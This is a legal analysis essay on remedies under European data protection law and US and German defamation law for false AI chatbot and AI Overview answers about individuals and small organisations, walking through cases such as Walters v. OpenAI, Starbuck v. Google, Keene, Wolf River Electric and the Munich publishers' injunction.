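The accuracy principle fits better, because it governs how a company handles data from day to day and does not depend on finding a particular entry. Holmen relies on that principle alone in his complaint and asks the authority to order OpenAI to comply with it. This avoids much of the difficulty, because an authority could ask how often the product still makes the false claim and whether the company has taken reasonable steps to stop it, without locating the claim in the model.

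The criticism is strongest for fabrications, which have no source text to correct. The right to rectification is therefore least useful against the errors that little-known people have most reason to fear. This is a good reason to enforce the accuracy principle more firmly, but it doesn't justify leaving these people without a remedy.

### The Italian fine

Until March 2026, Europe's only final GDPR decision on the launch of ChatGPT was from the Italian data protection authority, the Garante. The Garante had temporarily restricted the chatbot in March 2023, partly because of its inaccuracy. Within weeks, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. On 2 November 2024, the Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

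OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, but the court decided the case on the first, jurisdiction. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the Italian law firm Advant Nctm, explains the reasoning. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its European establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court held that if a company gains a recognised establishment in an EU country during an investigation, the whole case has to move to that country's authority, unless a final decision already exists.

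The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, so its judgment gives no guidance on accuracy. None of the breaches that Advant Nctm lists from the Garante's decision concerned false answers. They were about the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, age checks, an unreported data breach and OpenAI's failure to run an earlier information campaign. The firm expects the Irish regulator to take up these questions.

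The judgment helps explain why both noyb complaints ended up in Dublin. If the Austrian or Norwegian authority had kept its case and ruled against OpenAI, the company could have challenged the decision on the same ground. Complaints elsewhere had produced no published decision by March 2026 either, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. One was security researcher Lukasz Olejnik's complaint to the Polish authority about invented details of his life. In March 2026, the Garante could still appeal the judgment.

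### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal leaves the accuracy principle and the right to rectification unchanged, but it would narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This could help a business that only stores a model's weights, but it would do much less for a company whose chatbot answers questions about people by name. In June 2026 the law firm Advant Nctm still treated the outcome of the package as open.

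## Defamation suits by individuals in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so Americans who want a court to deal with false AI answers about them have mostly sued for defamation. American courts traditionally award money for defamation and seldom order corrections. Four people brought the five suits described here. By early December 2026, OpenAI had won one, a court had sent one to private arbitration, Meta had settled one, and two against Google were ongoing. None had produced a finding that an AI company defamed someone.

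### What a plaintiff has to prove

The details differ between states, but the person suing, the plaintiff, generally has to prove four things:

- a false and damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff;
- publication, which here means that at least one other person received the statement;
- fault on the part of the publisher;
- harm.

The level of fault that a plaintiff must prove depends on who they are. A private person usually has to prove negligence, which means that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have in the same position. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", which does not require spite. It means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, for example by publishing something it suspected was untrue. The Supreme Court introduced the actual malice rule in 1964 to protect criticism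 of officials, and it requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than most civil claims need. Someone prominent in one public debate can be a "limited-purpose" public figure, who has to prove actual malice only for statements connected with that debate.

All four requirements are hard to apply to AI answers. A court asks whether a reasonable reader would take the words as describing real events, and AI companies argue that no reasonable reader would, because the companies warn users about errors. Publication is hard to prove because most conversations with a chatbot are private. If a plumber asks a chatbot about himself and it falsely says he has a criminal conviction, he has no case on that answer alone, since nobody else has read it. The answer also doesn't prove that his customers were told the same thing, because chatbot answers vary.

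Fault is even harder to prove, because actual malice is a state of mind and nobody at the company writes or reads an answer before the user sees it. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge's ruling in one of the Google cases, Adams (2026) explains that the plaintiff has to trace the knowledge or recklessness to the people responsible for the publication, and that showing the organisation as a whole had the information isn't enough. At a newspaper, the people responsible are the reporter and the editor, but at an AI company they might be engineers who have never heard of the plaintiff.

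Harm may be harder for an individual to prove than for a business. Wolf River Electric, a solar company that is suing Google, says customers ended contracts with it, but an individual may never learn who read the AI's answer. Some states presume harm when the statement is serious enough, such as an accusation of a crime, but others, including Tennessee, do not.

### Section 230

AI companies may also have a defence that would block these suits entirely. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, an online service is not legally the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a plumber on Facebook, the plumber can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Courts have applied this rule even where the service knew about the lie and left it up.

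Section 230's protection does not cover information that the service itself helped to create or develop. It is unclear whether an AI company is at least partly responsible for creating its model's answers. Companies can argue that a model only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from web pages. But models can also produce claims that nobody else has written, such as the false claim that Jonathan Turley harassed a student in Alaska. Volokh argued in "Large Libel Models?" that Section 230 does not protect companies from claims over what their models compose, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

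The strength of the company's defence may depend on the kind of error. If a model accurately quotes a false web page, the company has a good argument, because the false statement came from someone else. Its argument is poor if the model made the claim up. With a conflation, both parts of the claim may come from web pages, but the claim is false because the model combined them.

Courts have had few chances to decide whether Section 230 applies to the output of AI models. OpenAI did not cite it when asking for judgment against the radio host Mark Walters, and none of Google's three arguments against the activist Robby Starbuck relied on it. A law clinic at New York University was still concerned enough about immunity to file a brief in Walters's case, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. If courts did apply Section 230 to model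 output as they apply it to users' posts, telling a company about a false claim would have no effect on its liability.

### Mark Walters and the invented embezzlement

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated shows about gun rights. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the most detailed account of his case. It is one side's version, but it relies on chat logs and sworn testimony.

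On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com, wanted a summary of a new lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had been friends with Walters for more than ten years. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. Then he started a new conversation and gave it only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.

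Riehl entered the link again, and this time ChatGPT claimed to have read the document and described a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When he asked once more, it named Mark Walters as the defendant, and when he asked for the paragraph about Walters, it generated one. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real complaint didn't mention him.

Riehl testified that he knew at once that the summary was wrong, since he had the real complaint. For a while, though, he suspected that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files that weren't public. He searched online, found nothing, and called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. He never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters both entered the same prompts word for word, and ChatGPT did not repeat it. Walters sued a month later without first telling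 OpenAI about the error.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence cannot support the claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds for the ruling.

She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as a statement of fact. OpenAI had warned him about errors in its terms of use and on the screen, ChatGPT's output had included a notice that it could not open the link, and its knowledge cutoff predated the lawsuit. Riehl also had not believed the answer. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge considered this ground sufficient by itself.

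The judge also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified, unopposed, that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would invent things. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman) quotes the judge's reply that on this argument a developer could not operate such a model, "no matter the care it took", without being liable for every mistake, which would be strict liability rather than negligence. She added that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure, so he needed to prove actual malice and had not.

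Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He had testified that the answer did him no harm, which defeated any presumption of harm. Georgia law also bars punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant, unless the plaintiff has first asked for a correction or retraction, and Walters had not.

### How a private person would have fared

Much of this depended on who Walters and Riehl were. Suppose instead that ChatGPT had told a customer that a plumber had embezzled from his last employer, and the customer had believed it and cancelled a job.

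| Ground | What counted against Walters | Would it defeat the plumber? |
|---|---|---|
| No statement of fact | General warnings, ChatGPT's reply about the link, and a reader who knew better | Much less likely, since only the general warnings remain |
| No fault | No evidence of negligence, and a public figure's duty to prove actual malice | Possibly, because he still has to prove negligence |
| No damages | No harm, and no request for a retraction | No, as far as the lost job goes |

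It is uncertain how far the warnings alone would protect a company. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters had compared OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip", who spreads a story while adding that it may not be true. The comparison is fair, because a warning under every answer gives the customer no reason to doubt any particular one, and the company invites people to rely on most of its answers. Goldman, a law professor who thought Walters's case hopeless, notes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, nobody has any reason to bring these suits.

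Proving negligence would probably be the plumber's main obstacle. He would need his own expert to explain what a careful developer does, and Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the market leader, more or less sets the industry standard that courts would compare it with. But Riehl was using a version of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI never generally assessed its accuracy about people. An expert could argue that a reasonable publisher would have done so. The plumber's case would also be stronger if he told the company about the claim and could show that it did nothing.

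Even if he won, he might recover only his provable losses. When a statement concerns a matter of public interest, the Supreme Court requires proof of actual malice for presumed or punitive damages, whether or not the plaintiff is a public figure.

### Jeffery Battle and private arbitration

Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator, sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023 after Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Bing had stated that the educator "was sentenced to eighteen years in prison" for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The case could have shown how courts treat statements that mix up two people, which are easy to prove false because the details are true of someone else.

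Instead, Microsoft asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. The court agreed and put the lawsuit on hold. The American law firm Haynes Boone, writing after September 2025, found nothing on the court's docket showing whether the arbitration had finished. Arbitration is usually confidential, so even a win for Battle might not help anyone else.

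A court can order arbitration only if it finds that the parties agreed to it, and people often agree by accepting a product's terms of use. Someone who has never used the product can more easily oppose arbitration, but victims of false answers commonly open an account to see what the model writes about them. They should read the terms first, or ask someone else to check the model's answers.

### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

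Starbuck, the conservative activist, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August. As part of the deal, Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, according to Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

No judge ruled on the claim against Meta, so the case sets no precedent. The settlement also does not show that Meta would have lost. A company may settle because a trial would be expensive or would expose internal documents, and a well-known activist with a large following can offer it something that most people cannot.

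### Starbuck's suit against Google

Two months later Starbuck sued Google in the same Delaware court, seeking $15 million. His complaint begins with Bard, Google's first chatbot, which in December 2023 linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles, videos and books that did not exist. He posted about this on X, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee asked him for details the same day, and he emailed them. In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month.

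Starbuck's suit concerns 22 later answers, dated 14 August to 17 October 2025, many of them from Gemma, a model that Google also offered as a chatbot. He is not suing over the earlier statements, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard. The 22 answers included accusations of sexual assault, stalking and a shooting. Google does not contend that any of the accusations were true. They look fabricated, since the names of the supposed accusers changed from one answer to the next and the cited news articles did not exist. Starbuck's lawyers had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, shortly before the first of these answers.

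Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the answers, had not alleged facts amounting to actual malice, and had not described any harm recognised under Tennessee law, which Google wanted the court to apply. Feiner reports that Google also blamed the misuse of developer tools to make the model produce errors. For the purposes of this motion, Google accepted that an AI answer can be defamatory.

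On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three arguments. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and under Delaware law success need only be possible, not probable. The ruling therefore contains no finding that Google did anything wrong.

To show publication, Starbuck had alleged that his children and colleagues received false answers, that a woman asked him about assault allegations she had seen in one of the answers, and that another person believed he had been at the Capitol. Adams did not yet require him to name these people. She also held that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, although the Georgia court in Walters's case had required it. She did not consider Google's disclaimers because nobody had yet established what they looked like or who had seen them. She held that Starbuck's fear of an attack on his family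 was sufficient harm, even under Tennessee law.

The letters to Google's legal department were important to the ruling on malice. Neither side had given the judge copies, so she did not know which false claims they listed. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same accusations, that they might have reached the people who control the model's answers, and that those people might have chosen to do nothing. Starbuck will have to prove all three. The first looks difficult to prove if the accusations in August and October were new, because letters sent before the model generated them could not have listed them.

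### A chatbot's statements about its maker

Starbuck also used the chatbots' answers as evidence against Google. According to the complaint, a Google chatbot's answers to him included claims that it had given false information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he could not call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its answers.

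Adams let both statements count for now. She thought the AI might keep track of its users and be able to examine its own design, and wrote that she would not disregard this possibility before seeing evidence, "sensational as that theory may be". Legal commentators have discussed the theory, including Calvert (2026) in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

This is a defensible reading of Delaware's lenient rules but a very weak account of language models. A model cannot count who received which answer unless Google's software gives it usage records, and a seven-digit number is the kind of arbitrary detail that models make up. Its weights do not give it access to its developers' intentions either, and a user who keeps asking why a chatbot is biased will often get an answer that accepts the premise. The complaint itself gives a reason to doubt Bard's statements about Google, since Bard wrote that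 Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck", and Starbuck says Google did neither.

Comparing how the model treats different people would be better evidence. The complaint includes one such comparison, in which Bard wrote arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to argue that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing member of Congress, should die for offending people. One pair of prompts proves little, because answers vary and small differences in wording can change them, but an expert could repeat the test hundreds of times with many names.

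The chatbot's statements may still matter in practice because they helped Starbuck reach discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Google's logs can show how many people received these answers, and its emails and training instructions can show whether anyone intended them. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible, so a plaintiff there may need more than a chatbot's statements to reach discovery.

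### James Keene's life sentence

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received ten years in prison. While in prison, he worked as an FBI informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. His conviction was later expunged, and his memoir became the Apple TV series "Black Bird". Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling in his suit against Google at length.

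Keene alleges that at least four false AI Overviews about him appeared between 24 May and 27 June 2025. Three came up when people searched for his net worth. One stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. The AI probably conflated him with Hall, who is serving a life sentence. Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that each time the company apologised and blamed an error by its AI.

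Google argued in its January brief that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to the summary in Mealey's *Google* (2026). On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, in the federal court in Chicago, disagreed and let the case proceed on three of the four statements. The excluded statement, that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", is close to the truth.

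Durkin could not assume that users had seen a disclaimer, because test searches by Keene's lawyers had shown none. He also rejected the argument that readers could have checked the Wikipedia link, because he thought a citation makes further research seem unnecessary. He distinguished Walters's case because Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen many signs that its answer was wrong, whereas someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts. That reasoning would help most low-profile people, whose customers are more likely to search for them than to question a chatbot at length.

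Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, adding statements from 2026. Google had not yet responded when Bot Mutiny reported the complaint's contents. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December. The new allegations allow each statement to be compared with what Google already knew.

| Date | What the AI Overview allegedly stated | Had Keene already reported this accusation? |
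|---|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | He is serving life without parole, in one version for three murders | Not at first; he complained on 27 May |
| 27 June 2025, apparently | He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes, except for the place |
| 15 June 2026 | The same, including Butner | Yes, about a year earlier |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" | Probably not the part about guns |
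| 27 September 2026 | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" | Probably not |
| 28 September 2026 | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | Probably not; the ten years are correct |

### Whether repetition after notice proves fault

Keene argues that Google's failure to stop these statements over seventeen months shows actual malice, which he must prove because the court treats him as a limited public figure. Adams notes that courts can infer actual malice when a publisher refuses to retract a false statement. The inference is easy to draw when a newspaper repeats an accusation after its subject has sent proof that it is false, because an editor has decided to print it.

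No editor decides to repeat an AI answer, and the model that generated the June 2026 answer about Butner may have had different weights from the one that generated the answer Keene complained about. Google could therefore argue that it accidentally published a new statement rather than deliberately repeating an old one. It could also argue that the staff who apologised to Keene had no control over AI Overviews.

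Probability weakens this defence. Suppose a company learns that 1 per cent of its answers about someone contain a particular false accusation, and that 1,000 people ask about that person. If the answers are independent, the chance that nobody sees the accusation is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. The company does not know which answers will be false, but it can be practically certain that at least one will. If it still changes nothing, that decision is hard to distinguish from a choice to publish the accusation.

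The same calculation applies to the model as a whole, since every developer can be practically certain that its model will produce a false statement about somebody today. Cason refused to treat that general knowledge as negligence. Notice matters because the company then knows which accusation is false, whom it concerns and which question produces it, and so has something specific it can fix.

Repetition alone should therefore not prove actual malice. It becomes strong evidence if the later answer makes the same accusation, the notice reached someone who could act on it, and the company had a workable remedy but didn't seriously try it. A company that applied a fix and tested it properly would not have been reckless if the claim returned a year later, though it might have been careless. Carelessness is enough for a private plaintiff, so notice should help a plumber more than it helps Keene.

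By this standard, the Butner statement of June 2026 is the best part of Keene's case. Google could simply have stopped showing AI Overviews for searches on his name. The ordinary results would have remained, so he and other users would have lost far less than if a chatbot had refused to discuss him. What Google did after each complaint is not yet public. The statements about guns and being a kingpin add little evidence of fault, because a complaint about a life sentence would not have warned Google about them. Starbuck's posts about Bard and Richard Spencer are similarly weak evidence of fault for the assault accusations Gemma generated two years later, although Adams was willing to consider the posts because Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

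### Notice, disclaimers, readers and cost

Someone who may want to sue should write to the company, describe each false accusation separately, give the facts, and expressly ask for a correction or retraction. Walters lost any chance of punitive damages in Georgia by not asking. The request should go both to the legal department and through the product's reporting form, so that the company cannot easily argue that the request went to the wrong people. If the model later makes a different accusation, the person needs to write again.

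The think tank AEI observed that the outcome of Walters's case rewards companies for disclosing their products' faults, which gives them a reason to add more warnings. But the Google cases suggest that a company will have to prove that the warning was on the screen when the reader saw the claim. Plaintiffs should therefore save the whole page, including any disclaimer in the small print, because the company will probably produce the disclaimer later if they leave it out.

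Testimony from a named reader who believed the claim is stronger evidence than a large estimate of how many people might have seen it. Starbuck's lawyer told the court that the two people who approached him would probably have to testify, and acknowledged that identifying them could be a problem. Keene's complaint names people who saw the false results, and the ruling refers to his family, friends and acquaintances. These people can prove publication, but his relatives presumably knew that he was not in prison for murder. In a state that follows the Georgia court's approach, their disbelief could count against him. A customer or employer with no reason to doubt the answer would be a better witness.

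These suits are slow and expensive. Walters's suit took almost two years, including time in federal court and three motions to dismiss, according to a brief he filed in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms and suspected that two of them charged more than $2,000 an hour. Starbuck needed nine months just to establish that his suit against Google could go ahead. Walters did get what he called "massive publicity", which is useful to a radio host but not to most private people. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins, so a plumber who lost one $5,000 job could prove his case and still end up poorer than if he had not sued.

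## Claims by companies and other small organisations

A business that loses customers over a false AI answer can usually calculate the loss from its contracts and quotes, which few individuals can do. In other respects, the law is often less favourable to companies. A company has no feelings, so it cannot claim for distress. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a business to show that a false statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. In Australia, companies with ten or more employees generally cannot sue for defamation, although smaller firms and non-profit bodies can.

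In Europe, a company also cannot rely on the GDPR, which protects only human beings. A limited company or an incorporated charity cannot demand rectification under Article 16 or complain to a data protection authority for free. When two publishers took Google to court in Munich in 2026, Google argued that the GDPR did not cover them, and the court agreed. The EU's AI Act did not help them either, because it only allows a complaint to a market surveillance authority. They won under German civil law, which protects a company's business reputation.

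### Firms that carry their owner's name

If an AI answer falsely states that "John Smith Plumbing" cheats its customers, John Smith can use the GDPR, because a sole trader and the business are legally the same person. If he turns the business into Smith Plumbing Ltd, customers will read the accusation the same way, but the GDPR's preamble excludes data about companies, including their names.

In *Schecke* (2010), which concerned a farming partnership named after its partners, the Court of Justice held that a legal person can rely on the EU Charter's data protection rights as far as its official title identifies a human being. The case is older than the GDPR, so it is uncertain how much it would help Smith, the founder of Smith Plumbing. A sensible test would be whether a claim about the firm tells readers something about him. If he is its only plumber, "Smith Plumbing defrauded pensioners"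 means that he did it. If the firm has forty employees and he retired years ago, the same sentence reveals little about him. An owner who is unsure whether the GDPR applies can make a request under it in their own name while the company pursues its own claim.

Owners and managers can also sue alongside their company. In the American case of Wolf River Electric, Volokh notes that four of the firm's officers joined it as plaintiffs, and that Google's AI Overviews had apparently named all four. Their claims would be weaker if they had not been named, because an accusation against a company does not automatically defame everyone who runs it.

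### Wolf River Electric and the lawsuit that never existed

Wolf River sells, installs and repairs solar panels in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said Google searches had put them off. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, quotes an AI Overview that employees had found in September 2024. The overview described the firm as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over hidden fees, misleading promises and high-pressure selling, but the attorney general had never sued the firm.

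The overview seems to have confused Wolf River with companies that Minnesota's attorney general did sue. He sued four solar sales companies in 2022 and four solar lenders in March 2024, and both dates appeared in different versions of the overview. One version counted Wolf River among the "solar lending companies", although it does not lend money. The cited pages included the attorney general's announcement and a local news report, neither of which mentions Wolf River.

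Google's autocomplete also suggested "lawsuit" when people typed the firm's name. One overview advised readers who felt misled to contact the attorney general, and the firm believes that several customers complained to him as a result. A Reddit user repeated the story of the lawsuit, creating a page that search products could later fetch. A disclaimer that generative AI is experimental appeared only if the reader clicked "Show more".

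The complaint lists the business that Wolf River lost over nine days in March 2025:

| Date | What happened | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A customer cancelled, mentioning lawsuits that came up on Google | $39,680 |
| 4 March | A potential customer refused a proposal because of the attorney general's supposed suit | $26,400 |
| 5 March | A customer cancelled even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false | $150,000 |
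| 11 March | A non-profit organisation cancelled a solar project and a lighting project | $174,044 |

These losses add up to about $390,000, far less than the firm is asking for. According to the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The listed contracts do not obviously support such figures. Contracts lost at the same rate for a year would total about $16 million, and the lost profit would be smaller because the firm no longer had to buy and install the panels. The link to Google is also stronger for some customers than for others. The non-profit referred to "several lawsuits in the last year", which does not closely match the overviews in the complaint.

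Even so, one proven cancellation is stronger evidence of harm than Mark Walters had against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the firm appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of real financial loss. If the firm establishes both points, it would probably have to prove only negligence.

The $24.7 million figure has already helped Wolf River keep its case in state court. Google wanted to move the case to federal court, which many large companies prefer. A defendant has 30 days to do so after learning that more than $75,000 is at stake. Wolf River had stated its losses in a letter that Google received with the complaint on 14 March 2025, but Google did not act until 9 June. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that this was too late and sent the case back to state court. He did not consider whether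 the overviews were defamatory. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) found no report of a state court ruling on that question by 15 November 2026.

### The Munich publishers' complaints to Google

The Munich case moved much faster. The judgment of Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) concerns a publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its subsidiaries, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The parent company runs an online shop, Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"). On 20 January 2026, this search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced a similar text.

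Between them, the two overviews contained claims that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money that customers had already paid, and changed names and web addresses to avoid being traced. Both overviews also linked the publishers to unrelated businesses and cited a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, but the warning did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages contained the claim about changing names, so the errors seem to include some fabrication as well as confusion between businesses.

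On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal letter, with a copy by email, demanding a binding promise to stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and referred the lawyers to a web form. Android Authority's account that Google did not answer is therefore wrong. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February a search still produced a text with similar main points. Google asked for further information on 24 February.

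The overview later changed to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which is about as good as a correction can be. The publishers still continued with their case, and on 28 May the court granted most of what they wanted.

### Why the court held Google responsible

Under German law, someone who makes a false statement is directly responsible for it, while someone who helps others spread it has more limited duties. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that search engines have these more limited duties and must act against a linked page only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation of the law. Google asked for the same treatment for AI Overviews. It argued that the publishers' letter and form had not shown an obvious violation, because Google could not tell whether the publishers had ties to the other businesses.

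LG München I decided that the overviews were Google's own statements. A list of results points to other people's pages, but the overviews answered the question in their own words, under their own headings, and added advice. Above all, they contained claims that did not appear on the linked pages. The court also noted that search engines have lighter duties because they cannot investigate every page they link to and because the internet would be unusable without them. Neither reason applies well to an overview, since Google can compare it with the cited pages without contacting anyone, and people can search without it.

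The court added that the publishers had nobody else to sue, because the law firm had written nothing false about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have no remedy. This argument is strong when an overview contains conflations or fabrications, but weaker when it accurately repeats a false page, because the victim can then sue whoever wrote the page.

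Google also argued at the hearing that people know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared these users with readers who see only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if further reading would correct it. The court also pointed out that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Four months later, Judge Durkin reasoned similarly about citations in James Keene's case.

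German law makes such cases easier for a small organisation than an American defamation suit. A claimant who wants the company ordered to stop does not have to prove that it was at fault, and when a factual claim damages a reputation, the party that made it has to show that it is true. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other businesses. PPC Land reports that the statement came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association. Google submitted customer reviews and forum posts complaining about undelivered subscriptions, poor service and unjustified demands for payment. The court held that unverified reviews by unknown users did not prove the accusations, and that none of them described people subscribing without knowing it. A charity that cannot prove to an AI company's staff that it never misused donations would be much better placed in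 a court that puts the burden of proof on the company.

### Objections and the appeal

Google stated in June that it invests heavily in quality so that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it does not address the complaint of a firm that an Overview describes falsely. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google also announced an appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The judgment is a preliminary injunction, a quick order that applies until a full trial or a higher court changes it. German procedure does not allow such cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court can rule on AI Overviews only in a full lawsuit.

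In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the patent and trademark law firm Grünecker is sceptical of the Munich reasoning. It points out that search engines have always selected and arranged information automatically, and doubts that putting the result into sentences should by itself make it the search company's own statement. It also warns that companies might start to block too much. The firm is right that fluency alone does not make a summary false or harmful, but the Munich court relied more on the claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.

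Grünecker thinks the duties after a complaint may matter more in practice. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained twice. But once a complaint arrives, Google has to compare the overview with its sources, even if the error is not obvious. This modest duty would have been enough to catch the error here, because an employee who opened the law firm's article would have seen that it was about somebody else.

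### Other German rulings on organisations

The Hamburg Regional Court had already held an AI company responsible for a false claim about an organisation in LG Hamburg (2025). On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. It claimed that Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, received a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. The court banned the claim on 23 September, less than seven weeks later.

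xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. Grok itself described its statements as based on facts, which would lead users to give them extra weight, and xAI had adopted them by presenting them on its account. The court valued the dispute at €10,000. Court and lawyers' fees in Germany depend on this value, so a case like Campact's is affordable for many small organisations.

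Campact also had an advantage that most victims of chatbots lack, because Grok had posted its answer publicly and the post was still online when the court ruled. Campact did not have to prove that other people could see the answer or that the model would produce it again.

Two other decisions favoured Google. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, Berlin's Regional Court II rejected a perfume company's claim. AI Overviews had mentioned the company's brands while presenting cheaper imitations, with links to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Munich and Berlin cases, explains that the Berlin court saw the overviews as a search format rather than Google's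 own advertising, because each statement had a link to a matching search result and Google does not sell perfume.

The Berlin ruling is a weak precedent against a firm like the Munich publishers. The claim concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the overviews had added little to what the search results contained. SKW Schwarz does not think the two decisions necessarily conflict. But the Berlin reasoning could help Google when an overview accurately summarises a page that is itself false. As with Section 230 in the United States, who is liable may depend on the kind of error, so an organisation should compare the answer with every cited page before it sues.

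### Whether a ban lasts longer than a fix

In Munich, Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because its system had since been revised through machine learning and no longer produced the disputed text. The court disagreed because Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, which is the usual way to avoid an injunction in Germany. Also, even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure that its algorithms would not repeat the claims.

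This view of the technology is realistic. The publishers could not tell whether Google had corrected the overview or the text had changed by chance. SKW Schwarz concludes from the judgment that switching off a particular answer is not enough.

The injunction is addressed to Google, so it remains in force when the company trains a new model, unlike a correction to one version's weights. If a new version repeats a banned claim, the publishers can ask the court to fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation or detain its managers for up to six months, without having to prove their case again from the beginning. Google therefore has a reason to test new versions for these claims before releasing them.

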